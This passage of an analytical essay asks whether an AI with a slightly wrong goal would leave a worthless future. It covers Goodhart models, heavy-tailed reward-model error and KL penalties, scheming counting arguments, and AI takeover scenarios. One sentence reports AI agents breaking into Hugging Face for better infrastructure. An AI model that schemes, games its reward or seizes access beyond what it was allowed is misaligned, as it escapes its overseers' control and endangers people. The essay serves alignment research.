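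The conclusion about the average is less secure. Consider a world that consists of the good 100-bit pattern repeated ten times. Counting all worlds equally gives it a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, but a program that states the pattern once and then repeats it might need only 130 bits, which would give it a weight of 2⁻¹³⁰. If worlds can be larger, repeating the pattern a billion times instead of ten takes only a few more bits but produces a hundred million times as many copies. If each copy adds the same value, value can grow faster than the weight falls. The same is true of the terrible pattern. With no limit on the size of worlds, the average could be hugely positive, hugely negative or undefined.

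Fixing the amount of matter brings back a limit, but the average then depends on how short a description of a mind can be. Writing out a brain connection by connection takes about 10¹⁶ bits. A much shorter description, consisting of a few physical laws and a simple starting state, might also generate brains, as perhaps happened in our universe. If that description took a few thousand bits, worlds with minds would still be rare, but vastly less rare than they are when every arrangement counts equally.

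Neither measure describes how matter actually comes to be arranged. Arbital similarly warns that its random utility function is not a draw from the goals that agents really have. Counting microstates equally also gives the wrong past for a half-melted ice cream. Nearly all the microstates that look like one were more melted a few minutes earlier, because the counting works the same way towards the past as towards the future. Anyone who remembers a firmer ice cream would therefore probably be wrong. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* explains that physicists can avoid this absurd result with the past hypothesis, the assumption that the universe began in a very special macrostate.

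The real universe did not begin as a random draw, and a universe of paperclips would not be one either. Identical pieces of bent metal make up a vanishingly small share of the microstates open to their atoms. Counting arrangements therefore can't show that such a universe is neutral, and the case for that still depends on paperclips having no minds. Counting does support the more modest claim that minds are very unlikely to arise unless some process, such as evolution or design, produces them.

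### If atoms can suffer

Panpsychism is the view that all matter has some experience, however slight. If it is true, minds of a sort are not rare at all. Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, explores the possibility in *Is there suffering in fundamental physics?*. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms, and the Earth has about 10¹⁰ people. If an atom had 10⁻⁷⁰ times as much sentience as a person, the two totals would be equal:

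10⁸⁰ × 10⁻⁷⁰ = 10¹⁰

With any more than that, the atoms would outweigh humanity.

Tomasik gives atoms some weight because he can't find a point at which a process becomes too simple to matter. Described abstractly enough, a hand pulling back from a hot stove by reflex and two protons pushing each other apart are both cases of a condition that leads to withdrawal. He thinks happiness and suffering, like consciousness, are matters of degree with no sharp cut-off. But he admits he doesn't know whether repulsion is worse for a particle than attraction, and he presents the essay as an exploration of the idea.

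The result depends on the weight of 10⁻⁷⁰, which nobody knows how to measure. If the weight were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, all the atoms together would count for 10⁻²⁰ of a person. Tomasik replies that fluctuations in empty space will continue for an inconceivably long time after the last intelligent being has gone, so they would eventually outweigh all the minds that ever existed, even at a much smaller weight. He concedes that this reply is weaker if, as Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2014, quiet empty space has no real fluctuations. Vinding, in *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, agrees that nobody can rule out suffering in the simplest physical processes, but he doubts that it exists there.

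Experience might also have no value unless it is pleasant or unpleasant. The philosopher Thomas Nagel held that experience itself makes life better, apart from the good and bad things in it. On his view, a universe of faintly conscious atoms might be good even if the atoms felt neither pleasure nor pain. *The Neutrality of Life* argues against him that life itself is neither good nor bad. If that is right, the atoms' experience would probably add no value.

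Even if atoms have feelings that count, they have them in gas clouds and dead planets as well as in paperclips. If each atom contributes the same amount wherever it is, those feelings add equally to the value of every arrangement of the same atoms, so the ranking of the arrangements doesn't change. Tomasik raises the possibility that the amount of sentience depends on the amount of energy, in which case nobody could change the total. A paperclip universe would still be as good as the same matter left alone, though no longer exactly as good as a universe with no matter.

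Panpsychism would make paperclips better or worse than untouched rock only if some arrangements of atoms were better than others for the atoms themselves. Tomasik wonders, for example, whether dense stars might contain less suffering than diffuse ones. But he says that working out which physical processes are more like suffering seems almost absurd at present, so panpsychism gives no reason yet to expect either paperclips or rock to be better.

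### Does a rock have every possible mind?

Many people who study the mind believe that anything that carries out the right computation has a mind. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain basic kind. If both claims are true, a rock may have every possible mind, and every arrangement of matter may contain every possible joy and agony.

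Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, goes through Putnam's argument. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules about which state follows which. Putnam chose one that alternates between two states, A and B, then took an object such as a rock and divided the time from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because outside radiation and gravity keep changing it. So we can define "A" as any state the rock is in during the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes, and "B" as any state it is in during the others. The rock has then gone through ABABABA, just as the automaton would. The same method works for longer sequences, including, it seems, the states of a brain during a toothache.

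Chalmers objects that an automaton's rules cover what the machine would do in other circumstances, as well as what it did. If a cloud had passed over the sun at 12:03, the rock might have gone into a state with no label. The rules also cover states that never came up in those seven minutes. But Chalmers then repairs the argument. An object with a reliable clock and a dial meets these requirements for any automaton that takes no input, and most physical objects probably contain parts that work as a clock and a dial. He concludes that automata that take no input are too simple to describe a mind.

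A brain has many parts, and what each part does next depends on the others. Chalmers therefore describes a mind as an automaton whose state is a list of parts, each in its own region of space. To fit this description, a rock would need separate regions that affect one another in all the right ways. In theory, an object could still fit it trivially if every region kept a record of what all the regions had done. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after 100 steps. With as many parts as a brain has, the object would reach the limits of the universe after matching only a fraction of a second of the brain's activity. Chalmers concludes that only a small fraction of physical systems carry out any given complex computation, which supports the premise that minds are rare.

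Chalmers admits his account is incomplete, because he thinks these giant contrived objects shouldn't count either but has no precise rule that excludes them. Critics have also attacked his appeal to what a system would have done in other circumstances. Chalmers mentions an argument by the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who doubted that blocking an idle connection could take away a system's experience. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that over a limited period every open physical system goes through the same sequence of states as a given program running on a given input. If experience depends only on what actually happens, the rock might therefore have experience too.

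*Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* replies to Putnam without relying on what the rock would have done. A list of whole numbers could "carry out" any program in Putnam's sense if we pair step 1 with the number 1, step 2 with 2, and so on. The pairing only lists the program's steps, and the numbers do no computing. The rock's physical states seem to do no more than the numbers. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir raises a different problem for Chalmers, which is that one system could implement several minds at once. That might mean that things like brains contain more minds, but it wouldn't mean that rocks contain any.

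Tomasik accepts Putnam's result as a sign that even simple systems have some slight mental life. Putnam himself took it to refute the idea that minds are computations, and if he was right, the result gives us no reason to think that rocks have minds. If the result holds and minds are computations, then a rock, a paperclip and a thriving city all contain the same minds, so on any view that values only minds, nothing anyone did could make the future better or worse. Anyone who holds such a view and thinks it matters whether the future contains people or paperclips has to reject either the result or the idea that minds are computations, and rejecting either is enough to block the argument that rocks have minds.

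## Why would a powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal end up with something worthless?

A universe of squiggles would be ordered, so the argument that it would be worthless depends on squiggles having no experiences. It is harder to argue that an AI whose goal resembles human values would produce something worthless.

Yudkowsky expects that if an AI's makers tried to give it everything people care about and got nearly all of it right, the future would still contain almost nothing of worth. This is surprising because a nearly correct goal seems like it should lead to a future nearly as good as possible, just as a cake with slightly too little sugar is still good.

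### Removing one value at a time

Yudkowsky claims in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it come, reliably and in detail, from human morals and "metamorals" (roughly, the standards people use to revise their morals). To support this, he describes minds that have nearly all of human values, with one thing missing.

Yudkowsky imagines minds that each lack one human value. One lacks boredom, so it finds the single best experience and replays it everywhere it can reach until the end of time. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything real. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, when none of this has happened. A third cares about everything except subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries but nobody is there to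 enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this third mind is possible, because consciousness still somewhat confuses him. He claims that some omissions would each be enough to make the future worthless, but not that every omission would.

Yudkowsky would welcome a strange future, but he thinks one full of worthwhile lives will exist only if something wants it and works to bring it about. The taste for variety is itself a human value that a paperclip maximiser lacks. This is a good reason to think that a machine without human values wouldn't aim at a wonderful future, but a weaker reason to think it would produce nothing good, because good things can also be by-products, as when birds nest in hedges that a farmer planted only to keep sheep in.

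The three examples differ in value when compared with an empty universe. On Sidgwick's view, a universe where nobody is conscious has zero value. The value of the endlessly repeated experience is less clear. If every repetition counts in full, the universe is enormously good. If only the first counts, the universe is worth one wonderful moment, which is almost nothing compared with what was possible but still better than nothing. It would be worth exactly zero only if the repetition cancelled the value of the first experience.

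The example of the mind with false feelings is even less clear, because a hedonist, who thinks that only pleasant and unpleasant experience matters, would see little wrong with it. Carlsmith dislikes machines that supply false experiences, but still thinks it would be worth giving up a lot to get a universe of bliss instead of paperclips. So "almost nothing of worth" is most convincing when it means a tiny share of the best attainable future. Only the example without consciousness gives much support to the claim that the result would be neutral.

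The examples also depend on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a future has ten valuable features, each scoring 1 when fully present, and an AI leaves one out. The total falls from 10 to 9 if the scores add up, but from 1 to 0 if they multiply. *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, a LessWrong post, explicitly assumes that human values add up, and notes that values which multiply would need different treatment. The argument in Yudkowsky's essay holds only if values combine in a way much closer to multiplication. Multiplication seems right for consciousness, since a discovery or a friendship may be worth nothing if nobody experiences it. It seems less right for novelty, because most people would rather relive one good day forever than never have lived.

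### Faces without noses

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, objects that these are very particular ways of being slightly wrong. In a passage Carlsmith quotes, she compares the claim about values to a claim that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face at all. But machine-learning systems that imitate faces don't make that kind of mistake. Almost none of the pictures on a website of computer-generated faces are blatantly abnormal, and the errors she has in mind don't include missing noses. A system that learned human values from examples might likewise get them all slightly wrong without leaving any out.

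One reply is that a face generator only has to produce a typical face, while an AI that maximises its idea of a good future is more like a system that searches every possible picture for the one that scores highest on its idea of a face. That picture might resemble nothing the system has seen, even if its idea of a face works very well on ordinary photographs. So a good record on typical cases isn't enough. But the reply doesn't restore Yudkowsky's examples as evidence, because they show only that some errors would be fatal, and Grace asked how common such errors are.

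Elsewhere Yudkowsky makes the more general claim that if you had an exact 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, its value would fall off rapidly as you mutated it. He doesn't calculate this, at least in the passage Carlsmith quotes, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Flipping one bit might change the eighth decimal place of some quantity, or it might reverse a sign and turn pursuing pleasure into pursuing pain. The result depends on how the specification is written and which mutations are likely. Errors from training on examples needn't resemble random bit flips, so "slightly wrong" has no fixed meaning until we know where the error comes from.

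### From a wrong goal to a random point

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith looks for a formal argument that would cover slight errors in general. The closest he has seen comes from the literature on Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The relevant version is extremal Goodhart, in which a measure tracks what we care about in familiar conditions but not at extremes. For example, a smiling face usually indicates a happy person, but a world with as many smiling faces as possible would probably contain many smiling dolls and might contain no people.

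Carlsmith's reconstruction goes roughly like this:

1. Within a limited range of outcomes, a slightly wrong utility function gives high scores to roughly the same outcomes as the true one.
2. An extreme optimiser searches a much larger range, and there the two sets of scores are no longer correlated.
3. So the fact that an outcome has the highest possible score on the wrong function tells us nothing about its true value.
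4. We should therefore expect it to have the average true value of a random point in the whole range.
5. A random point is boring, at least to someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of random matter, so the outcome will be boring too.

A highly ordered universe could be no better than a random one. Suppose we pick the person in a city whose surname comes last in the alphabet. Surnames carry almost no information about height, so our best guess is that this person is of average height, even though we didn't pick at random. Likewise, an AI that selects the universe with the most squiggles may have made a very precise choice that is no better than a random one in terms of value.

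Carlsmith calls the argument imprecise and says it doesn't establish that a utility function has to be exactly right if something will optimise it without limit. At the very least, he thinks, people need to say a lot more about when and why the correlation breaks down. The conclusion depends on step 2, which is an assumption. The outcome would be better than a random point if a trace of the correlation survived at the extremes, and worse if the correlation reversed.

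Step 4 also depends on what "a random point" means. A universe of randomly arranged atoms would contain at most one mind, whereas an AI that fills galaxies with copies of one object multiplies whatever that object is worth. A universe filled with small happy minds would be enormously good, and one filled with small suffering minds would be enormously bad. The average value of the universes that AIs with wrong goals would build therefore depends on how often those goals involve minds, and what kind.

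### When error crowds out value

It is possible to test step 3 in a simple model. Let V be the true value of an outcome and X the error in the AI's measure, so that the score the AI sees is

U = V + X

V and X both have a mean of 0, and they are independent, so knowing one doesn't help you predict the other. V has a normal distribution (the bell curve) with variance 1. We represent an AI that pushes for a high score by looking only at outcomes with some large U and taking the average V among them.

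Suppose first that X is also normal with variance 1. The probability that an outcome with score u has true value v is then proportional to

exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(u − v)²/2)

which is symmetrical around v = u/2. The expected value of V is therefore U/2. Half of any increase in the score is real value, and this remains true however high the score goes.

This is because extreme values of a normal variable are so rare. A score of 10 could come from a value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a value of 0 and an error of 10. The densities of these combinations are proportional to e⁻²⁵ and e⁻⁵⁰ respectively, so the first is about 70 billion times as likely.

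Now let X be heavy-tailed, which means that extreme errors are much less rare. A standard example is Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose density is proportional to 1/(3 + x²)². A value of 0 with an error of 10 is now about 20,000 times as likely as two fives. To get the average, write p for the density of U. Because V is normal with variance 1, differentiating p gives an exact formula:

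expected V at score u = −p′(u) / p(u)

For large u, nearly all of the score comes from the error, so p has almost the same shape as the density of X. Putting that density into the formula gives 4u/(3 + u²), or roughly 4/u.

| Score U | Expected V if the error is normal | Expected V if the error is heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With heavy-tailed error, selecting for a higher score at first raises expected value, which peaks at about 1 when the score is slightly above 3 and then falls towards 0. At a score of 100, the AI has found an outcome with a huge error and roughly average value, which matches Carlsmith's step 3. The pattern is the same if the AI accepts any score above a threshold t instead of one exact score, since the expected value is then roughly 3/t.

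The difference comes from the shape of the t distribution's tail rather than its larger variance. A normal error with the same variance, 3, would still give an expected value of U/4, which is 25 at a score of 100.

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa worked through this kind of model in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023), and called the result catastrophic because optimising hard ends up no better than not optimising at all. They also considered heavy-tailed true value. If value and error have equally heavy tails, a very high score is equally likely to come almost entirely from value or almost entirely from error. If value has sufficiently heavier tails than error, nearly all the optimisation goes into value.

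This is a serious gap in the case for a worthless future, because the value of possible futures may well be heavy-tailed. The populations that Bostrom thought possible are far too large to fit the top end of a bell curve. An AI with a flawed measure of value might then reach a very high score by finding one of those futures, or by finding something that its measure overrates by just as much. We can't tell from the model which would happen, because nobody knows how the errors in a real AI's goal are distributed over the outcomes it could bring about.

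The model also leaves out the breakdown that Carlsmith describes. Specialists class the model as regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a measure also selects for noise. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* gives nearly the same equation and calls this kind the most fundamental, because nobody can avoid it. The model assumes that the measure relates to value in the same way everywhere, and catastrophe comes from rare large errors, whereas in the example of the smiling dolls the relationship itself changes. A reviewer of the 2023 post made this criticism and thought it implausible that error would behave like independent noise. For instance, a good judge of research proposals might rate ordinary ones accurately and still fall for one containing superhumanly clever manipulation.

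In a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Thomas and Kwa explained that others had already formalised extremal Goodhart, and that they found it more interesting to show that things could go wrong even when the error is independent of the true value. Independence also limits the damage, because selecting for a high score then does no worse on average than choosing at random. Without independence it can do worse, even if the measure is unbiased. So if an average outcome is neutral, this model supports a neutral outcome at worst, and it doesn't cover cases where a wrong goal leads to something actively bad.

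### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The same question arises in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the main model to get high predicted rewards. The reward model always has some error. Developers have commonly added a penalty for moving too far from the original model, hoping to keep the main model's answers within the range where the reward model is accurate. They usually measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models choose their words with identical probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more.

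Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this penalty can fail when the rewards are heavy-tailed. For any average reward and any limit on divergence, however small, some change to the model's behaviour reaches that reward within that limit. The proof takes the outputs with rewards above some huge number t and raises their total probability to c/t, for some constant c. This raises the average reward by about c or more. As t grows, the probability c/t falls and the divergence shrinks to zero.

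Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom illustrates how little divergence this takes. If rewards above 1,000 came up 1% of the time, the average would rise by at least 10, with a divergence of about 0.15. If rewards above a million came up once in 100,000 times, the average would rise by at least as much, with a divergence of only about 0.0003. A model like this behaves almost exactly as before, but very occasionally does something with an extremely high score. If true value is light-tailed, its average will be no higher than at the start.

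Kwa and colleagues showed that true value grows without limit as the developers relax the penalty if value and error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit. They also proved general versions of the threshold result above. Both sets of theorems describe which behaviour is possible or optimal. In the heavy-tailed case, they don't show that training would find the catastrophic behaviour. The researchers thought it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing, which might allow true value to grow too.

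They then measured two reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the pieces of words that language models work with), and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. In most of these tests, the rewards looked roughly normally distributed. The results for Starling on random sequences were ambiguous but consistent with light tails.

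Random samples rarely contain extreme cases, so the researchers also used a search method to look for sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with 0.3 for the chat model's usual output, but the chat model was extraordinarily unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would have required a divergence of more than 13 and raised the average reward by only about 0.02, whereas in the theorem a small divergence produces a large gain in reward.

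The models were small, even for 2024, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed rewards also don't guarantee light-tailed errors, although Kwa and colleagues considered them a strong sign. They warned that later sources of reward could have heavy tails, since many quantities in the world do. For example, the reward for an agent that trades shares should depend on its profits, and financial returns are heavy-tailed.

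Light tails haven't prevented trouble in practice. Gao and colleagues (2023) found that when a language model is optimized too hard for a flawed reward, its performance on the true objective begins to fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because error and value aren't independent, so whatever earns a mistakenly high reward may also make the answer worse. If so, the reassuring theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes independence.

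Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the measure is correct on average at every level of true value, V. V is normal with variance 1. The measure is perfectly accurate when V is above 1 or below −1, but between these limits it has a normal error with variance 4. The highest scores then nearly all belong to mediocre outcomes with large errors, because an accurate score of 10 would require V itself to be 10. Kwa and colleagues say the expected value of V tends to 0 as the score rises. A direct calculation gives 1, because the mediocre outcomes most likely to get a very high score are those with V near 1. In either case, optimising harder soon stops adding value, even though every distribution in the example has light tails.

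### Features that use up resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model an AI whose measure of success includes only some of the features of the world that people care about. All of these features compete for limited resources, so the AI takes resources away from the ones its measure leaves out and eventually drives them to their minimum. Kwa and colleagues cite this work as one reason to expect real value to fall when something optimises a flawed measure very hard.

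Suppose 30 units of resources must be divided among three features, and each feature is worth the square root of the resources it gets. The best division is 10 units each, for a total value of about 9.5. An AI whose goal leaves out the third feature will divide the resources 15, 15 and 0, for a total of about 7.7, but this is still 82% of the best total. If the total value were instead the product of the three amounts, it would fall from 1,000 to 0. Pushing a feature to its minimum therefore makes the future worthless only if the remaining features are worth little without it, which is the same assumption Yudkowsky's examples needed.

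In a well-known comment that Carlsmith quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly notes that if a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it controls, it will often set the others to extreme values. We may care about one of those other variables. Carlsmith thinks this "really doesn't cut it" as an argument for fragility, although he doesn't explain why. One problem is that an extreme value could be extremely good. Competition for resources solves this problem, because it gives the AI a reason to reduce the features its objective leaves out.

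For paperclips, this argument is better than the one from random points because it doesn't require the final arrangement to resemble a random one, and it explains why there would be no minds. A machine that gives minds no weight will use their atoms for something else, and on Sidgwick's view a universe without minds is neutral, however it is arranged.

But the argument covers only features that get in the way of the AI's goal. An AI has no reason to remove other features, and it will keep any that help it, which may include something like curiosity. The minimum can also be below zero. A person's happiness can be negative, for example, and an AI will make it negative if unhappy workers take fewer resources to run than happy ones. And the argument doesn't apply to an AI whose goal includes minds but gets something else about them wrong. That AI would fill the universe with minds of some kind,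 which might be very good or very bad.

### Are people paperclippers to one another?

Carlsmith thinks the argument from extremal Goodhart may prove too much, because it applies to any difference in values, however small. People's values also differ, at least slightly. If any slight difference leads to a worthless future under extreme optimisation, then nearly everyone is a paperclip maximiser from everyone else's point of view.

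Some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or with people living in machines that supply ideal experiences. Yudkowsky describes both as futures that have lost everything of value. If these friends would still hold their views after careful thought, they are effectively paperclippers relative to Yudkowsky. He also compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible on balance, with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible. The two groups think in similar ways and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it to be empty. To the classical utilitarians, an empty universe would be exactly as good as one full of paperclips.

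The writer Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, explains why such differences are easy to miss. Moral systems agree about everyday cases, such as giving to charity and not stealing from the poor, because people developed all of them to fit the same judgments about those cases. When people take them to extremes, the systems lead to very different outcomes. In Alexander's caricatures, utilitarianism ends with a universe full of rats on heroin, and religious morality ends with people singing hymns forever inside giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

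The same problem might arise even between people who seem to agree completely. Carlsmith credits Carl Shulman with the example of classical utilitarians who, after much thought, settle on slightly different ideas of the best possible pleasure. One wants to fill the galaxies with "hedonium-1" and another with "hedonium-2". If small changes to happiness destroy as much of its value as Yudkowsky suggests, each would regard the other's galaxies as nearly worthless. By this reasoning, people would even be at odds with their future selves, because reading a book or falling in love can change someone's values a little. Carlsmith says clearly that this isn't Yudkowsky's view, but that the abstract argument leads there unless something stops it.

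Yudkowsky argues that an AI has a reason to correct false beliefs about the world, because they make its predictions fail, but has no similar reason to correct a wrong utility function. Many different sets of values are consistent and could survive the AI's own reflection. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky founded, adds that the first such minds will be made up of conflicting parts, and that their final goals will depend on the details of how they resolve the conflicts. Carlsmith replies that human minds have conflicting parts too, and that nothing outside us corrects our values either. AIs may start further from us than we do from one another, but someone would have to show that people start close enough together to avoid the same problem.

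One reply is that people's values would converge if they thought for long enough. People have similar bodies, genes and ways of thinking, and share much of their culture, so convergence is more plausible among people than between people and machines. Carlsmith considers convergence among people a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The disagreement between classical and negative utilitarians counts somewhat against it, because both groups have already thought a good deal about the question. Convergence wouldn't have to be perfect if small differences turned out to be harmless. But anyone who says that has given up the general argument that slightly different values lead to a worthless future, and has to explain why small differences are harmless between people but not between people and AIs.

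Another possibility is that values saturate, so extra resources matter less and less. Someone might want a comfortable life, a happy family and a thriving town, and have no further selfish use for a galaxy. Suppose an agent with r galaxies gets r/(r + 1) of its maximum possible satisfaction. Two such agents who split 200 galaxies equally would each get 99.0%, while an agent with all 200 would get 99.5%. Sharing therefore lowers each agent's satisfaction by half a percentage point compared with having everything. If satisfaction grew in proportion to galaxies, sharing would halve it. Agents whose values saturate thus lose little by compromising, although one that could safely take everything would still gain slightly by doing so. Carlsmith adds that if saturation solves the problem between humans, people could ask whether they can build AIs whose values saturate too.

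Carlsmith attributes much of the problem to extreme optimisation. The argument always involves an agent that becomes vastly more intelligent, turns its values into a consistent utility function, gains control of everything and rearranges all matter to get the highest score. He finds this frightening whoever the agent is. People have never had to agree on a utility function to live together, because laws, incentives and limits on power mean they never have to find out what the others would do as dictators of the universe. One reader of his essay compared the situation to that of the Neanderthals, who might have wondered whether they would still be around today. The reader doesn't regard their extinction as significant evidence that the world has become much less valuable. Our ancestors presumably had different values from the Neanderthals, but nobody then had the power to optimise the galaxies.

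The model with heavy-tailed error partly supports this reply, because expected value was highest under moderate selection and almost disappeared under extreme selection. But it matters how someone limits the optimisation, because Kwa and colleagues showed that an AI can stay statistically very close to ordinary behaviour and still make enormous errors on the rare occasions when it departs from it.

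Dividing power among many agents doesn't guarantee a valuable future. If one AI wants staples and another wants drawing pins, they may trade peacefully for ever without producing anything of value. Carlsmith thinks good values need enough power behind them to protect them, but not complete control. He also believes that a great many people, if given complete control, would create a future far better than one full of paperclips, which suggests that values can differ somewhat from one's own without being worthless.

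## Are the goals of trained AI systems anything like a random draw?

An AI with a wrong goal could fill the universe with mindless objects, or with minds that live well or badly. Which is likely depends on where the goal comes from. In *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, Yudkowsky (2011) claimed that "most random utility functions result in sterile, boring futures". He was answering AI researchers who might find it parochial to build a machine that shares "our values", as if a galactic civilisation had to consist of humanlike creatures. He replied that people who want a strange and varied future can't leave an AI's goals to chance, because a machine with a random goal wouldn't share their taste for novelty and diversity and would probably fill its part of the universe with something pointless.

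Developers train AI systems on human writing and human judgments, and nobody plans to build one with a random goal. Critics therefore doubt that we can learn much about the goals of trained systems from a claim about random goals.

### Drawing a goal instead of a world

Arbital's *Random utility function* makes the claim more precise by weighting possible goals by simplicity, so that a goal whose shortest program takes K bits has a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. The entry allows refinements, such as leaving out programs that never finish or goals that no physically possible machine could pursue. It uses "complexity of value" for the thesis that, if a machine's goal were drawn at random with these weights, the attainable outcome that best satisfied that goal would, with very high probability, have almost no goodness.

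If a specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits), the length Yudkowsky used in his remark about mutations, its weight is about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁸. The goal of making as many copies as possible of some small object might need only a few hundred bits, which would make it vastly more likely. The odds of drawing a worthwhile goal would improve if many variations on the 1,000 bytes were nearly as good, but Yudkowsky thinks few of them would be.

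A random arrangement of matter is a final result, but an AI with a random goal searches for whatever best satisfies that goal and can copy it across galaxies. Rare draws therefore matter much more for goals than for arrangements of matter. Suppose one random goal in a million is to create happy minds and all the others are to make squiggles. On the scale where the best future scores 1,000,000, the typical result is 0 but the average is 1, as good as the present world. If two more goals in a million are to create minds in agony, at −1,000,000 each, the average falls to −1. So even if Yudkowsky is right about most random goals, the average could be positive or negative.

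Counting the possible arrangements of a gas works because its molecules move randomly from one arrangement to another, but nothing makes AI systems move through possible goals in the same way.

### Three answers to one question about a circle

*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, illustrates the problem with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if we join two random points on the circle, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint. The question has no answer until we specify how to pick the chord, and the post applies the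 same lesson to the goals of future AIs.

A reader objected that the choice of method hardly matters, because almost any method without human values built in would rarely produce a mind that values human happiness. The reader imagined a language model with a quadrillion layers and every possible setting of its internal numbers. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, but only a tiny fraction of those would be friendly. The post's writer replied that very few of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The writer added that nobody knows how hard it would be to set up a process that produces AIs that don't kill people.

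The reader then put the odds of a friendly superintelligence at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹ for a random network, perhaps 20% after training on human text, and maybe 50% after further training, adding that these were the first numbers that came to mind. On these figures, training on human text raises the odds from practically zero to 20%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the training data and very little on the count.

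Overcoming odds of 1 in 10²⁴⁰⁸, or about 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰, takes only 8,000 bits of relevant information. That is 1,000 bytes, or about 170 words of English. Language models train on trillions of words, many of them about what people want and regret, so their training data contains plenty of information about human values. The harder question is whether this information shapes an AI's goals or only its knowledge of people.

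In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that language models absorb human values from text along with knowledge, and that these values help them focus on what is relevant. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. He also argues that language models have no drives of their own because, unlike living things, they don't have to keep themselves going, so their goals come from what users ask for. But a language model might predict human values without sharing them, just as a good poker player can predict what an opponent wants without wanting it too. And the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face looked for better infrastructure even though they had no bodies to maintain.

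### Why didn't the network fail at addition?

Counting arguments have already given wrong predictions in machine learning. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) discusses a counting argument from Carlsmith's report on scheming, where an AI pretends to share its makers' aims while planning to gain power later. According to this argument, an AI could scheme for the sake of almost any goal, whereas an AI that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to do well in training. There are therefore "more" possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

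Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to a network that learned to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of ways to assign an answer to every pair has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of the ways that get the 992 examples right get almost everything else wrong. If training picked one of these at random, the network would fail on any new sum, but it can generalise to sums it hasn't seen. Networks that fail to generalise can exist, because Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced some that got nearly all of their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. These networks' internal settings were usually quite similar to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

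Belrose and Pope blame the idea of a random draw on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. Used carelessly, the rule gives every event a 50% chance, because it either happens or it doesn't. Belrose and Pope also think that a goal is a description people apply to a pattern of behaviour, and that training is unlikely to produce an AI with a separate component that could hold any goal. If they are right, the idea of a random draw probably doesn't describe anything in the AI.

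Several readers replied that a sensible count would give more weight to simple possibilities. The rule for addition is much shorter than a table of arbitrary answers, so a weighted count correctly predicts that the network will learn to add. Arbital's definition already has such a weighting, so the addition example barely weakens it. One reader pointed out that a network with a wrong rule for addition gives wrong answers, which training can correct. But a sufficiently capable AI with a wrong goal might give all the right answers during training, because that would serve almost any goal.

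Another reader wondered what the counting adds once simplicity explains which goals a system learns. If a coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true figure is near 60%. The reader also mentioned a game-playing agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to fetch a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right rather than to the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training rounds was enough to fix this, although a vast number of stranger rules would also have fitted the new examples.

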